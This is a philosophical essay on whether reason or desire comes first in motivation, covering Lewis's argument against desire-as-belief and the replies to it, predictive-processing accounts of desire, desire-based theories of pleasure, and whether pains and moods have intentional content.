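For Searle, rationality comes before desire because its requirements are already part of having beliefs, desires and a language. Making a statement commits a person to justifying it, and ordering a beer in the ordinary way commits a person to paying for it. People don't need a separate faculty of reason to apply these requirements, or a further desire to be bound by them. If the drinker comes to want to pay, it is because he recognises that he has a reason to.

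A Humean about motivation can agree with much of this. Smith distinguishes reasons that justify an act from reasons that explain it. The drinker owes the money whatever he desires, and this justifies paying. But it doesn't explain why he pays, because someone can admit that he owes money and still leave without paying.

Searle's answer to the man who slips out is that there is a *gap* between a person's reasons and her decision. Someone deciding how to vote has to assume that her beliefs and desires haven't already settled the matter, and only people such as addicts are moved by their desires without a gap. Clara could therefore recognise a good reason to go and still stay in bed. But the gap makes it harder to explain why she goes. If her reasons left open whether she would go, and nothing else made the difference, we can say only that she acted on one reason and not another. Searle admits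 that the experience of a gap doesn't guarantee that there is one in the brain.

### A desire behind every act

The Humean can say that Clara wanted to keep her promise more than she wanted to sleep. Piper denies that this explains why she went. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she argues that the closer philosophers come to finding a desire behind everything people do, the closer they come to a "blanket metaphorical description of behavior" that explains none of it. If the only evidence for Clara's desire is that she went, then "she went because she wanted to" is no more informative than "she went on purpose".

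Piper also describes the Tabwa, a people who, on her account, find the usual notion of a desire unintelligible because nothing in their experience corresponds to it. One could teach a Tabwa man to describe his life in terms of desires, much as a patient may learn to describe his in psychoanalytic terms, but persuading him wouldn't show that the new description was more accurate. This kind of evidence is contested, since a people may have desires without having a concept of desire, just as people had blood pressure before anyone had a concept of it. But Piper doesn't need the Tabwa for her main point, which is that to explain an act by a desire, one has to be able to say what it would have been like for something else to cause it.

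Piper's alternative is Kantian. On her view, reasoning can directly move people to act, and desires are only one of the things that do. A person first has to make sense of herself and her situation, including what she wants, rather than starting with a set of desires and using reason to serve them. Searle and Piper both put rationality before desire, but in Searle's account a person binds herself by what she says and does, whereas Piper's agent is answerable to reason whether or not she has promised anything.

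Piper's charge is fair against Lewis's inclusive use of "desire" for whatever moves us. It is weaker against Sinhababu, who holds that a desire does more than cause action. It also brings pleasure when its satisfaction starts to seem more likely, brings displeasure when its satisfaction starts to seem less likely, and draws attention to whatever bears on it. We can check for these effects separately. If Clara wants to keep her word, she should be uneasy when the car won't start, feel relieved when it does, and tend to keep looking at the clock. If she showed none of these signs, we would have some reason to doubt that she had the desire.

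His account also distinguishes wanting something from being averse to its opposite, which helps explain why Clara would be delighted if her neighbour cancelled. Her delight makes little sense if she gets up because she wants to help him, since cancelling would frustrate that desire, but it makes good sense if she is averse to breaking her word, since a cancelled promise can't be broken. So the Humean can say something informative about which desire she has. But he can't show from her unease that the desire came before her judgement that she ought to go, because Nagel would expect the same unease from a desire that her judgement had produced.

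### Wanting as believing

Perhaps the debate about which comes first rests on a mistake, because Clara's desire to go is itself a belief. This is the *desire-as-belief* thesis. If it is true, there is only one basic attitude, not two.

In *Desire as Belief*, Gregory (2021) defends a version on which wanting to do something is believing that you have a reason to do it. He compares desire to disbelief. Disbelieving that it will rain is just believing that it won't, so disbelief is an ordinary belief with a particular content, not an additional attitude. Similarly, Clara's wanting to go would be an ordinary belief that she has a reason to go. It would be correct or incorrect like any other belief, and it would also dispose her to act.

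Gregory's main argument combines the Humean claim that only desires motivate with a claim Humeans usually reject, that beliefs about one's own reasons can motivate. If both are true, those beliefs must be desires. He adds that such beliefs can fail to motivate. A soldier may believe that he has most reason to charge and have no motivation to do it. The argument doesn't apply to beliefs about other people's reasons, so Clara can think that Caesar had a reason to cross the Rubicon without being moved to do anything.

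He formulates the thesis in terms of reasons because people seem able to want what they think is bad. In Velleman's example, Satan wants evil because it is evil, but Satan presumably sees *some* reason for being evil. On older versions of the thesis, wanting something is believing it to be good. Piper gives counterexamples to one of these versions in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*. A rich woman may sincerely believe that a fair redistribution of wealth would be good but want to keep hers, and someone may believe that it would be good to trade in his 1956 Volkswagen but want to keep it for ever.

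The examples show only that actual people don't always want what they think is good. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) treats the thesis as a claim about fully rational people. Even many Humeans could accept that claim, since they can allow that rationality requires beliefs and desires to match, as long as the two remain separate states. Lewis tried to refute this version of the thesis.

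### Lewis's argument

Clara's brother promised their late father that he would keep the family shop. The shop is losing money. Clara doesn't know whether he will keep it, or whether it would be good if he did. Let *A* be the proposition that he keeps it, and *H* the proposition that it would be good if he kept it. Write $C$ for her credences and $V(A)$ for how strongly she desires *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis that Lewis attacks is:

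$$V(A) = C(H)$$

If Clara is rational, she wants her brother to keep the shop exactly as much as she believes it would be good. Every proposition has a corresponding *H*, and the equation must hold for any credences a rational person might have, so it must still hold after she learns something new.

Lewis's other premise, *Invariance*, is that learning that *A* is true doesn't change how strongly she desires *A*. He treats the value of *A* as an expected utility, which weights each way *A* could be true by its probability given *A*. Learning *A* doesn't change those weights, because they are already conditional on *A*. So her desire could change only if the value of some fully described possibility changed. But a full description already includes what is good in that possibility, so she needn't consult her own opinions about goodness to evaluate it. Lewis imagines a case in which pain is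 the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terribly for ever. He says he has to value that case highly, although he gives it negligible credence.

Now suppose that Clara learns *A*. Her credence in *H* becomes her old credence in *H* given *A*, written $C(H\mid A)$. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, this is now the strength of her desire for *A*. According to Invariance, the strength hasn't changed. Therefore:

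$$C(H\mid A) = C(H)$$

*H* has to be *independent* of *A*. Her brother's keeping the shop can't be evidence for or against the claim that it is good that he keeps it, and this must stay true whatever else she learns.

It won't stay that way. Suppose Clara starts with a credence of 0.25 in each of the four combinations. Then the family's accountant, who has seen the books and knows her brother's plans, assures her that her brother won't break a promise that wasn't worth keeping. This rules out the combination in which *A* and *H* are both false, so she has learned that *A* or *H* is true. She divides that combination's 0.25 equally among the other three.

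| | Before | After learning that *A* or *H* is true |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps the shop, and that would be good (*A* and *H*) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He keeps it, and that wouldn't be good (*A*, not *H*) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He sells it, and keeping it would be good (*H*, not *A*) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He sells it, and keeping it wouldn't be good (neither) | 1/4 | 0 |
| Credence in *H* | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credence in *H* given *A* | 1/2 | 1/2 |

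The last two rows agreed before Clara spoke to the accountant, but now they disagree. The thesis implies that her desire that her brother keep the shop now has degree 2/3. If she then hears that he will keep it, her credence in *H* falls to 1/2, so the thesis implies that her desire falls too, whereas Invariance implies that it stays at 2/3. Since Clara changed her credences just as probability theory requires, Lewis concludes that the thesis is false.

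This is the simpler argument of 1996. The 1988 version considers evidence that makes a proposition more likely without making it certain. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that as the evidence gets stronger, Clara's credence in *H* changes linearly, while the value of *A* changes as a ratio of two linear functions. Except in trivial cases, the two can't stay equal. They add that requiring only approximate equality doesn't help, because the gap can be large.

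### Which premise to give up

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reply that Lewis has shown three claims to be inconsistent: the desire-as-belief thesis, Invariance, and the claim that *A* and *H* are sometimes correlated. Humeans give up the thesis, but its defenders can instead give up either of the other two claims, depending on the case.

They can deny the correlation if Clara treats facts and values as independent, so that her credence in any combination of them is the product of her credences in each. Suppose she learns something purely factual, for example that her brother has renewed the shop's lease, and her credence that he will keep the shop rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The four entries in the table become 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Her credence in *H* is 0.5, and so is her credence in *H* given *A*. Purely factual evidence will never make these two credences differ.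 The accountant caused trouble by telling her something about both facts and values.

People do hear such mixed remarks, though, and they often take someone's choice as evidence that it was a good one. Bradley and List say that we should give up Invariance in those cases. Once Clara trusts her brother's judgement, the news that he is keeping the shop is a reason to think more highly of keeping it, so she may reasonably want it more. After the accountant's remark, the correlation is reversed. Half of her remaining credence that the shop is worth keeping came from the possibility that he sells it, and the news rules that possibility out, so it isn't strange for her to want it less. Bradley and List conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only where one of its premises is false.

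Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance altogether. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis uses, the value of a proposition measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. Someone almost certain to survive the day won't be excited to learn that she will, and a proposition she is already certain of has neutral value. They also think that Lewis's defence of Invariance requires descriptions of the world that specify their own goodness, which a believer in goodness needn't accept. Their replacement for Invariance creates a problem for the belief-desire programme. If a desire becomes neutral once its object is certain, Mary's happiness about Schroiber's victory can't be explained by her being certain of it and still wanting it. Reisenzein's theory of joy therefore needs a different notion of desire from Jeffrey's.

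Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, keeps Invariance and rejects the table. The table treats *H* as a separate proposition that may be true or false whether or not *A* is. Campbell argues that a defender of the thesis can't accept this. Let *G* be the proposition that something good happens. It would obviously be good if something good happened, so by the thesis *G* has a value of 1, and by the same reasoning its negation has a value of 0. The overall value of how things stand is therefore just the credence in *G*. It is also the average of the values of *A* and not-*A*, weighted by their credences. When Clara becomes certain of *A*, the average reduces to the value of *A*, which gives:

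$$V(A) = C(G\mid A), \quad\text{and so}\quad C(H) = C(G\mid A)$$

Her credence in *H* was always her conditional credence that something good happens *if* her brother keeps the shop. Learning *A* can't change it, because it is already conditional on *A*. If we replace *H* with *G* in the table, the accountant's remark raises her credence in *G* from 1/2 to 2/3, but her credence in *G* given *A* stays at 1/2, and so does her credence in *H*.

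This requires a proposition whose probability always equals a conditional probability. In 1976 Lewis argued that there can't be one. Campbell points out that this would be a different argument against the thesis, and that philosophers still dispute Lewis's result. The difficulty is still real, because to believe something is to take it to be so. If *H* isn't true in some possibilities and false in others, it is hard to say what Clara takes to be so when she believes *H*.

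Hájek and Pettit reject the assumption that the content of *H* stays fixed while Clara's credences change. If "good" depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, as "here" depends on the speaker's location, then *H* may be one proposition before she meets the accountant and another afterwards. Lewis anticipated this reply and called it too easy a victory, since with no limits on how *H* may change, one can always find some proposition with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that the victory counts even if it is easy, and that several established theories of value make goodness depend on the judge in this way.

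Gregory's version has a different first equation from the one Lewis attacked. According to *Desire as Belief*, the strength of a desire matches how *weighty* the person believes the reason to be, not how confident she is that there is one. Clara may be 99 per cent sure that the sunshine gives her a reason to sit in the garden, but want to sit there only slightly because she thinks the reason is slight. Under Lewis's equation, this would be one of her strongest desires.

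An example from Bradley and Stefánsson suggests that some such change is needed whatever one thinks of Invariance. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You have a credence of, say, 0.95 that it would be good to save Ann, and the same credence for Bob. You want both of them saved about twice as much as you want either one saved. If desire equalled credence in goodness, your credence that it would be good to save both would have to be about 1.9. No credence can be higher than 1, so goodness has to come in degrees.

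Someone may be unsure how much weight a reason has. Suppose Clara thinks it equally likely that her promise is a reason of weight 10 and that it is one of weight 2. The natural answer is that her desire has a strength of 6, the average. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a rule of this kind for goodness, and argued that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson think that Broome's thesis is consistent with decision theory, provided that the contents of the propositions about value can change, which brings back Hájek and Pettit's moving target. So Gregory avoids Lewis's theorem as Lewis stated it, but he may face a later version of it if he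 wants to combine weight with credence.

### The soup kitchen and the paint

Even if the mathematics works out, wanting doesn't always look like believing. Milona's review of the book describes Kunal, whose friend asks whether he wants to help at a soup kitchen. Kunal says he is exhausted and doesn't much want to, but thinks he has most reason to help, so they should go. He is in the same situation as Clara, and Gregory has to say that he does want to go. Gregory replies that people who say they don't want to get up often mean that they want *not* to get up, and that if the kitchen closed early, Kunal might well tell his partner that he had wanted to go. Milona suspects Kunal is using "want" in two senses, a loose one for any state that aims at something and a narrower one for the state he says he lacks. If so, the claim that only desires motivate is defensible only if "desire" is used in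 the loose sense, which was Piper's complaint about Lewis.

A desire without the belief is a harder problem. A man who has been working in the sun sees a vat of creamy red paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie. He feels strongly drawn to drink it, though he knows it is paint and would taste awful, and is convinced that he has no reason at all to drink it. If his desire were a belief that he has a reason to drink it, he would be blatantly contradicting himself, and he doesn't seem that confused. Milona suggests that the man's desire *presents* drinking the paint as worthwhile, much as Ruth's eyes present her two lines as unequal.

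Gregory could reply that the man has an appetite, such as thirst, and not a desire. But thirst alone doesn't explain why the paint attracts him when a vat of grey water wouldn't. Gregory also argues against comparing desire to perception. When an experience conflicts with a belief, we judge whether someone acts rationally by the belief, so if desires were only appearances, it would be hard to see how they could make an action rational, as they seem to. If Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan doesn't, Vernon has a reason to buy one that Jordan lacks, even if both would enjoy it equally. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, answers that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence, and that the perceptual view does better on this point. The man at the vat is still drawn to the paint even though he has all the evidence he could need.

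### Predictions that come true

Some neuroscientists and philosophers reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *Predictive processing* is a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and works to reduce its prediction errors. The theory applies naturally to perception, but desire looks like a problem for it, because a prediction seems to be a kind of belief. Clark (2020) acknowledges this in *Beyond Desire?* and proposes that desires are webs of such predictions, some of them placed to bring about actions.

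Reaching for a cup shows how this is supposed to work. The brain predicts the sensations of an arm already moving towards it. The signals from the muscles and joints don't match, because the arm is still. The brain could reduce this error by revising its prediction, but it briefly gives the signals little weight, so the prediction persists and reflexes move the arm until the sensations match it. On a larger scale, Clara might predict that she will be on her neighbour's doorstep at nine, and reduce the error by driving there.

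One objection is that people often expect what they don't want. A smoker who has failed to give up nine times may confidently expect to smoke tomorrow and badly want not to. If wanting were expecting, his expectation would be a desire to smoke, and his desire not to smoke would be an expectation he knows to be unfounded. A defender can reply that the prediction that moves him is not the one he would report, and belongs to another part of a large system. The view also faces the dark room puzzle. A creature that wanted only to avoid prediction errors could stay somewhere dark and silent, where nothing would surprise it. The standard answer is that animals have built-in predictions that they will be fed, warm and in company, and these would soon fail in a dark room.

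Both answers rely on predictions that persist despite contrary evidence, which raises the question of whether they are still beliefs. Models of *active inference*, a mathematical form of the theory, make this question precise. They contain no quantity called desire, but many of them use two sets of probabilities. One is for what the agent expects to happen if it acts in a certain way. The other, called its *prior preferences*, is for the outcomes it acts to bring about. Setting aside the value these models also give to gathering information, the agent picks the act with the highest expected logarithm of the prior-preference probability.

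Suppose a model of Clara gives a preference of 0.9 to keeping her promise and 0.1 to breaking it. The logarithms of these numbers, about −0.11 and −2.30, serve as utilities. If she sets out, she has a 95 per cent chance of getting there, so setting out scores 0.95 × (−0.11) + 0.05 × (−2.30), or about −0.22. Staying in bed scores −2.30, so she goes. By Smith's test, the 0.9 has the direction of fit of a desire, and it isn't her credence that she will keep her promise. If she hears that the road has flooded, her expectation of arriving falls, but the 0.9 stays the same, and she looks for another road.

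Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press (2020) object that theories of this kind leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained, and ask what becomes of beliefs and desires in them. Junker and co-authors turn the objection into a dilemma. An *optimistic* version of predictive processing reduces everything like a desire to something like a belief. It needs fewer kinds of mental state, but philosophers and cognitive scientists would have to greatly revise how they explain action. A *preference* version allows states that play the role of Humean desires. It can explain more, but it distinguishes belief from desire much as ordinary decision theory does.

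A defender of the optimistic version can point out that both sets of numbers are probabilities, so the brain might store and use them in the same way. Even if it does, that wouldn't make the 0.9 a belief. If Clara *believed* to degree 0.9 that she would arrive, the news of the flood would give her a reason to lower that number. But the 0.9 measures how much keeping her promise matters to her, so it can stay the same without any mistake on her part.

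## Pain, pleasure and moods without an object

Clara's sense of duty has a content, that she keep her promise, whatever kind of attitude it turns out to be. A toothache doesn't obviously have a content, and neither does the mood of someone who feels low but not about anything. If such states are about nothing, they can't be beliefs or desires, and not all mental states have intentionality.

### Wanting the sensation one is having

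Belief-desire theorists can try to treat what is good or bad about a feeling as a desire about that feeling. The pressure of a massage, the warmth of the sun, the taste of a beer and the smell of fresh bread are usually all pleasant, but Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, can't find a feeling that they all share. This is awkward for the felt-quality theory, which *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* defines as the view that each pleasurable experience is pleasurable because of the way it feels. Heathwood thinks these experiences are all pleasant because the person having them wants to be having them.

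Wanting a sensation isn't enough to make it pleasant. Someone who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it tells him that the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't pleasant. So he has to want the sensation *for its own sake*. He also has to want that particular sensation, not just one of its kind. Suppose a man longs for the taste of Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he loved as a child, but finds it far too sweet when he finally gets a bowl. He wanted a taste of that kind for its own sake, and he got one, but he doesn't want the particular taste that is now in his mouth. Heathwood's final formula is that a sensation is pleasant at a certain time if and only if the person having it desires at that time, for its own sake, that this very sensation be occurring. The person needn't want it to continue, since a woman who passes a garden may enjoy the scent of the flowers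 without any inclination to slow down.

The formula explains why pleasant and unpleasant sensations are opposites, since wanting a sensation to occur is clearly the opposite of wanting it not to. If pleasantness and unpleasantness were just two more qualities of sensations, it would be hard to say what made them opposites. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, for example, sound different, but neither is the opposite of the other.

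Aquinas held that nobody can want what they already have, which would make the formula impossible to satisfy. Heathwood replies with the example of a miser whose dirty car is out in the rain, and who wants it to be there because the rain will wash it for free. Heathwood uses "desire" to mean being in favour of something, whether it is past, present or future. Like Reisenzein's theory of joy, his account therefore can't use the notion of desire in Jeffrey's decision theory.

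Heathwood claims that a desire makes the taste of a beer pleasant, not that pleasures are desires. The taste is neither a belief nor a desire, so his proposal fits the looser reduction that Lewis considered in 1994, which allows something contentless in addition to belief and desire.

### Do we want pleasant things because they are pleasant?

On Heathwood's theory, the taste of a peach is pleasant to people because they want it. This seems backwards, since most people would say that they want to taste a peach because the taste is pleasant. Heathwood compares the problem to the one Socrates raised for Euthyphro, which was whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them.

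Heathwood replies by distinguishing what people want before an experience from what they want during it. Before Zoe bites into a peach, she wants to taste it because she expects the taste to be pleasant. Heathwood can accept this, because on his theory she is expecting to want the taste while she has it. But while she is eating, the taste is pleasant only because she wants it. Heathwood admits that this is the less intuitive answer, but he thinks it is much easier to accept than the corresponding view of morality, which implies that a brutal assault would have been permissible if God had approved of it.

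Wanting something for its own sake can still have a cause. The sweetness of the peach may well cause Zoe's desire to taste it, even though she can't name a further aim that tasting it would serve.

Fred Feldman's counterexample is more difficult. A scientist studies dizziness by making himself dizzy, and after years of this he comes to want the dizziness for its own sake. Feldman thinks it may still not be pleasant. Heathwood replies that if the scientist favours the feeling for itself, and not for what he can learn from it, then he is attracted to it, so he likes it, so he finds it pleasant. He suggests that we resist this conclusion only because we wouldn't enjoy dizziness ourselves. Heathwood's mother, who can't bear spicy food, would make the same mistake if she denied that he gets pleasure from a vindaloo.

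This reply brings the theory close to circularity. If favouring a sensation is just liking it, Heathwood has explained pleasure by something very like pleasure. He can point out that people can favour other things in the same way without having any pleasant sensation, as the miser favours his car's being in the rain. But that makes Feldman's case more plausible, because if the miser can do this, perhaps the scientist can favour a sensation without finding it pleasant.

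### Pains and itches

On the parallel account of pain, a sensation is a pain if the person having it wants it not to be occurring, and wants this for its own sake. Heathwood himself rejects this account. People don't want to feel a mild itch, which is why they scratch, but a mild itch isn't painful. Pain isn't just strong unpleasantness either, because a pinprick is a very mild pain and severe queasiness isn't a pain.

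He therefore offers the formula as an account of *unpleasant* sensations instead of painful ones, and argues that unpleasantness is what matters morally. He imagines a torturer, Tina, who makes her victims wear itchy wool, feeds them rotten food and holds their heads under water, but takes care never to cause anything that strictly counts as pain. People who say that it is wrong to inflict needless pain surely mean to condemn Tina too.

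That is convincing about the morality, but it leaves Heathwood without an account of pain. He says he doesn't know what distinguishes painful sensations from other unpleasant ones. A desire may explain why a toothache is unpleasant, but not why it is an ache rather than an itch. Perhaps aches and itches differ in what they are about.

### Brentano's thesis

Brentano claimed in 1874 that all mental phenomena, and nothing else, are directed at an object. He divided them into three classes. In a *presentation*, a person simply has something in mind, as when she hears a note or thinks of a triangle. In a *judgement*, she accepts or rejects what she has in mind. The third class, *love and hate*, covers every way of being for or against something, including desire, the will and the emotions. Judgements, loves and hates all depend on presentations, because nobody can reject or love something without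 having it in mind.

This resembles a division into belief and desire, plus a third class that both depend on. Maya's idea of a sulking dragon, which she neither believed nor wanted to be true, would be a presentation. Brentano's love is very close to what Heathwood means by desire, since both are ways of favouring something.

Brentano held that pain has an internal object. When we feel pain, the mind is directed at a sensation, just as it is directed at a sound when we hear. Few philosophers now accept this. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, observes that many of them treat Brentano's thesis as so obviously false that they don't argue against it. It sounds silly to ask what a pain in the ankle is about. Colin McGinn argues that we distinguish a visual experience from what it is an experience of, but make no such distinction for pains. Searle holds that nervousness,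 elation and undirected anxiety needn't be about anything either. Other critics reject the thesis's claim that *only* mental phenomena are directed, since plants turn towards the light.

Textor (2017), in *Brentano's Empiricism and the Philosophy of Intentionality*, thinks that Brentano was advising his readers on what to look for in their own minds, not trying to define the mental, as some objections assume. A wine taster who asks whether you "get hay in the nose" wants you to notice a quality that you might otherwise miss, and doesn't think there is hay in the glass. On Textor's reading, Brentano's talk of being directed at an object is likewise a metaphor that helps people notice something about their mental acts when they recall them. This reading answers the complaint that "directed" is obscure, and the joke that digestion must be directed too because something is digested. But someone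 who follows Brentano's advice and recalls a morning of anxiety might still find no object that the anxiety was directed at.

Kriegel, in *Brentano's Concept of Mind*, compares the thesis with the discovery that water is H₂O. We first identify water as a clear, drinkable liquid and then find out what it is made of. On Kriegel's reading, we first identify mental phenomena as the ones we are aware of from within, and Brentano then claims that their underlying nature is intentionality. If so, it needn't be obvious that an ache has an object, just as it isn't obvious that water contains hydrogen, but the thesis does need evidence.

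### Crane's defence

Crane doesn't let the words "of" and "about" decide the question. He asks whether a state presents something to the person who has it, and in what way. His argument about pain, applied to Owen's sprained ankle, goes as follows:

1. The pain feels as though it is in Owen's ankle, not in his mind.
2. Owen can't concentrate on the pain without concentrating on his ankle. If the pain were a private object in his mind, it would be hard to explain why.
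3. Feeling a pain is therefore a way of being aware of one's body, and the object of Owen's pain is his ankle.
4. The pain has the two main features that philosophers associate with intentionality. Its object needn't exist, since an amputee can feel a pain in a missing foot. And it presents its object in one way and not another, since Owen feels his ankle as an ankle, not as an arrangement of tendons, bone and muscle.

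Other attitudes also have the first feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* notes that people can admire Sherlock Holmes as well as Albert Einstein, whereas Cleopatra can't kiss someone who doesn't exist. Crane's encyclopedia article, also called *Intentionality*, has a simpler argument about pain. Someone could have two pains that felt exactly alike, except that one seemed to be in her right hand and the other in her left, so the pains would differ in what they are directed at.

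Undirected anxiety is harder for intentionalists to explain. Someone who can't say what she is anxious about may still be anxious about something, because people don't always know the contents of their own minds. But Crane doesn't think we can find the object just by finding the cause. If a drug made a man hate his neighbour, the drug would be the cause of his hatred, but the neighbour would be its object.

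Crane asks instead what common element makes directed and undirected anxiety both anxiety. If undirected anxiety is about nothing, that element has to be a bare feeling, or *quale* (plural *qualia*). Defenders of qualia usually hold that the same quale could accompany different states, so that green things might look to one person as red things look to another. If anxiety had its own quale, there could be someone whose contentment felt just like other people's anxiety. Crane finds this very hard to believe.

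His alternative draws on Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that emotions are ways of apprehending the world. An anxious person is anxious for herself, and the world seems potentially disturbing to her. The world seems colourless and pointless to a depressed person, and nothing seems worth doing.

That describes many moods well, but Searle could instead say that anxiety is a bare feeling together with its usual effects, such as jumpiness and poor concentration, so a contented person who had the feeling wouldn't be anxious. Crane objects that these effects involve intentionality, since a jumpy person jumps at noises. But a state can have effects that are about something even if the state itself isn't about anything. For example, a fever can make a patient irritable with her family, but the fever isn't about them.

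Crane defends only *weak intentionalism*, which says that every mental state has intentionality but may have other features too. *Strong intentionalism* says that intentionality explains everything about how a state feels. Crane's encyclopedia article gives the naggingness of a toothache as an example of something essential to a pain but not directed at anything. A weak intentionalist can accept this, but a strong intentionalist has to explain the naggingness by what the toothache represents or how it represents it.

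### Pain in mid-air

Voltolini (2013), in *The Mark of the Mental*, argues that even weak intentionalism is too strong. If depression had the world as its object, it should be possible to be depressed about a world that doesn't exist, just as an amputee can have a pain in a foot that doesn't exist. But it isn't clear what being depressed about a nonexistent world would be. If "the world" just meant the Earth, a depressed astronaut's mood would get a new object when she travelled far enough. Crane thinks that a state's object makes it the state it is, so on his view she would then be in a different state.

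Voltolini doesn't accept that pains have body parts as their objects either. He thinks that the amputee's pain merely seems to be in a certain place, just as an oar in water looks bent. He imagines laser beams that meet at a point in the air and send a single beam into someone's brain, so that she feels a pain in front of her. There is no body part for this pain to be directed at, not even a missing one. Crane could say that the pain is directed at a region of space, but then a pain in the toe would change its object whenever the person moved. Pains can also migrate. If the same pain moves from a woman's left big toe to her left index finger, Crane has to say that she has had two pains.

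The last example is a good reason to deny that a pain's object makes it the pain it is, but a weaker reason to deny that the pain has an object. A conversation can move from the weather to politics and still be the same conversation, and it is about something throughout.

The comparison with the oar may even help Crane. Seeing a straight oar as bent is a standard example of an experience that represents something incorrectly. If the amputee has a similar illusion about where his pain is, he must be in some state that represents a place. Voltolini could answer that this state is the amputee's awareness of the pain, not the pain itself. But then the pain is the object of that awareness, which is roughly Brentano's view.

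### Damage or a command?

Owen's pain is directed at his ankle, and Michael Tye holds that it represents the ankle as damaged. On this view, the pain has the same direction of fit as a belief, and it is inaccurate if the ankle is unharmed. An itch would presumably represent some milder disturbance of the skin. This would begin to explain how aches differ from itches, which Heathwood couldn't do.

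But information about damage needn't hurt. Owen could learn from an X-ray that he has torn a ligament and feel no pain. Voltolini also notes that Tye attributes the same content to a masochist's pleasurable sensation as to anyone else's pain. Tye explains the difference by the further feelings that accompany the two sensations. If so, that content doesn't account for what most people dislike about pain.

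According to *imperativism*, which Colin Klein defends in *What the Body Commands* (2015), a pain has the content of a command, roughly "Protect this ankle!" Commands are neither true nor false, and they have the same direction of fit as desires. On this view, Owen's pain is enough to explain why he limps. An itch has a different content, a command to scratch.

The two accounts treat lasting pain differently. Suppose Owen's ankle still hurts a year after it has healed. If pain represents damage, his pain is an illusion, and like Ruth's illusion of unequal lines, it persists even though he knows the truth. If pain is a command, his pain isn't inaccurate, but there is no longer any point in obeying it. Many people with chronic pain would probably prefer the second description because it doesn't call their pain an illusion, but that is a weak argument for it.

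A command needn't hurt either. Owen can ignore a sign telling him to keep off the grass without suffering. People with a rare condition called *pain asymbolia* say they feel pain but don't mind it, and they do little to avoid it. Klein thinks they have lost the ordinary care for their bodies that makes other people take pain's commands seriously. Heathwood's theory describes them more simply, as people who have the sensation but no desire for it to stop.

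The best account may therefore combine the two approaches. The sensation's content, whether damage or a command, would make it a pain, and a desire that it stop would make it unpleasant. A reductionist might count the command as a desire too, since it has a desire's direction of fit. But when Owen knows that his ankle has healed, he may want only to dance and have no desire to protect it, even if his pain still includes the command to do so.

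### Inverted Earth

Strong intentionalists have to show that content determines how every experience feels, not just pain. Speaks (2009), in *Inverted earth*, describes intentionalism as the view that how an experience feels *supervenes* on its content, so two experiences can't differ in feeling without differing in content. Block (1995), in *Qualia*, says that hardly anyone could deny that there are ways it feels to see, to hear or to have a pain. The dispute is about whether we can describe these feelings in terms of intentionality, function or thought.

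*Inverted Earth* (Block 1990) provides the standard counterexample to intentionalism. It uses colours because they are easier to swap than pains. Inverted Earth is like Earth, but everything has the opposite colour, so the sky is yellow. The inhabitants' colour words are also swapped, so they call the sky "blue". One night, scientists put colour-inverting lenses in Ines's eyes and take her to Inverted Earth, where she replaces her double. She wakes up and notices no difference. At first her experience wrongly represents the sky as blue. But Block thinks that after enough years among yellow skies and people who talk about them, her experiences would come to have the same contents as the natives'.

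| | Colour of the sky | What the experience represents | How the sky looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines on Earth | Blue | Blue | As blue things look to her |
| Ines on her first day there | Yellow | Blue | The same |
| Ines years later | Yellow | Yellow | The same |
| A native, without lenses | Yellow | Yellow | As yellow things used to look to Ines |

Years later, Ines's experience has the same content as the native's but feels different, so content doesn't determine feeling. Her experience also feels the same as it did on Earth but has different content, which counts against *converse intentionalism*, the view that an experience's feeling determines its content.

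Intentionalists can deny that the content ever changes. Some say a visual experience represents whatever human vision evolved to detect with it. Ines's ancestors evolved under blue skies, so on this view she goes on misrepresenting the sky as blue for the rest of her life. But suppose lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of Owen. This "swampman" would have no evolutionary history, so on this view his states would represent nothing, and a strong intentionalist would have to say that the swampman's ankle didn't hurt.

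Some people think that the content of experience depends on things outside the person. Macpherson argues that Inverted Earth is more damaging to them than philosophers had supposed, at least if they also hold the traditional version of this view about beliefs. The combination might be awkward. On the traditional view, living on Inverted Earth would change what Ines means by "blue", and so what she believes. If her experiences kept their old content, she would correctly believe that the sky is yellow while seeing it as blue, and she would never notice the conflict.

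All of this is compatible with Crane's weak intentionalism. Ines's experience is about the sky throughout, and a weak intentionalist can explain how the sky looks to her partly in terms of qualia.

### Searle's alternative

Searle (1983) takes intentionality to be a biologically fundamental capacity. According to a review of his *Intentionality*, he holds that the brain both causes intentional states and realises them in its structure. He explains intentionality by asking what would satisfy each state, for example what would make a belief true or what would count as carrying out an intention. He doesn't try to analyse intentionality into anything simpler.

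Searle also reverses the usual order of explanation by treating perception and action as the primary forms of intentionality, and belief and desire as weakened versions of them. Suppose that Owen, limping downstairs, sees the banister and reaches for it. His visual experience is satisfied only if the banister is there *and* is causing the experience. His intention to grasp the banister is satisfied only if the intention causes him to grasp it. Without these causal requirements, the experience would be something like a belief that the banister is there, which can be true however he came to have it. The intention would be something like a desire to be holding the banister, which is satisfied even if a nurse puts his hand on it. If Searle is right, building intentions out of beliefs and desires means explaining a primary form of intentionality in terms of derivative ones.

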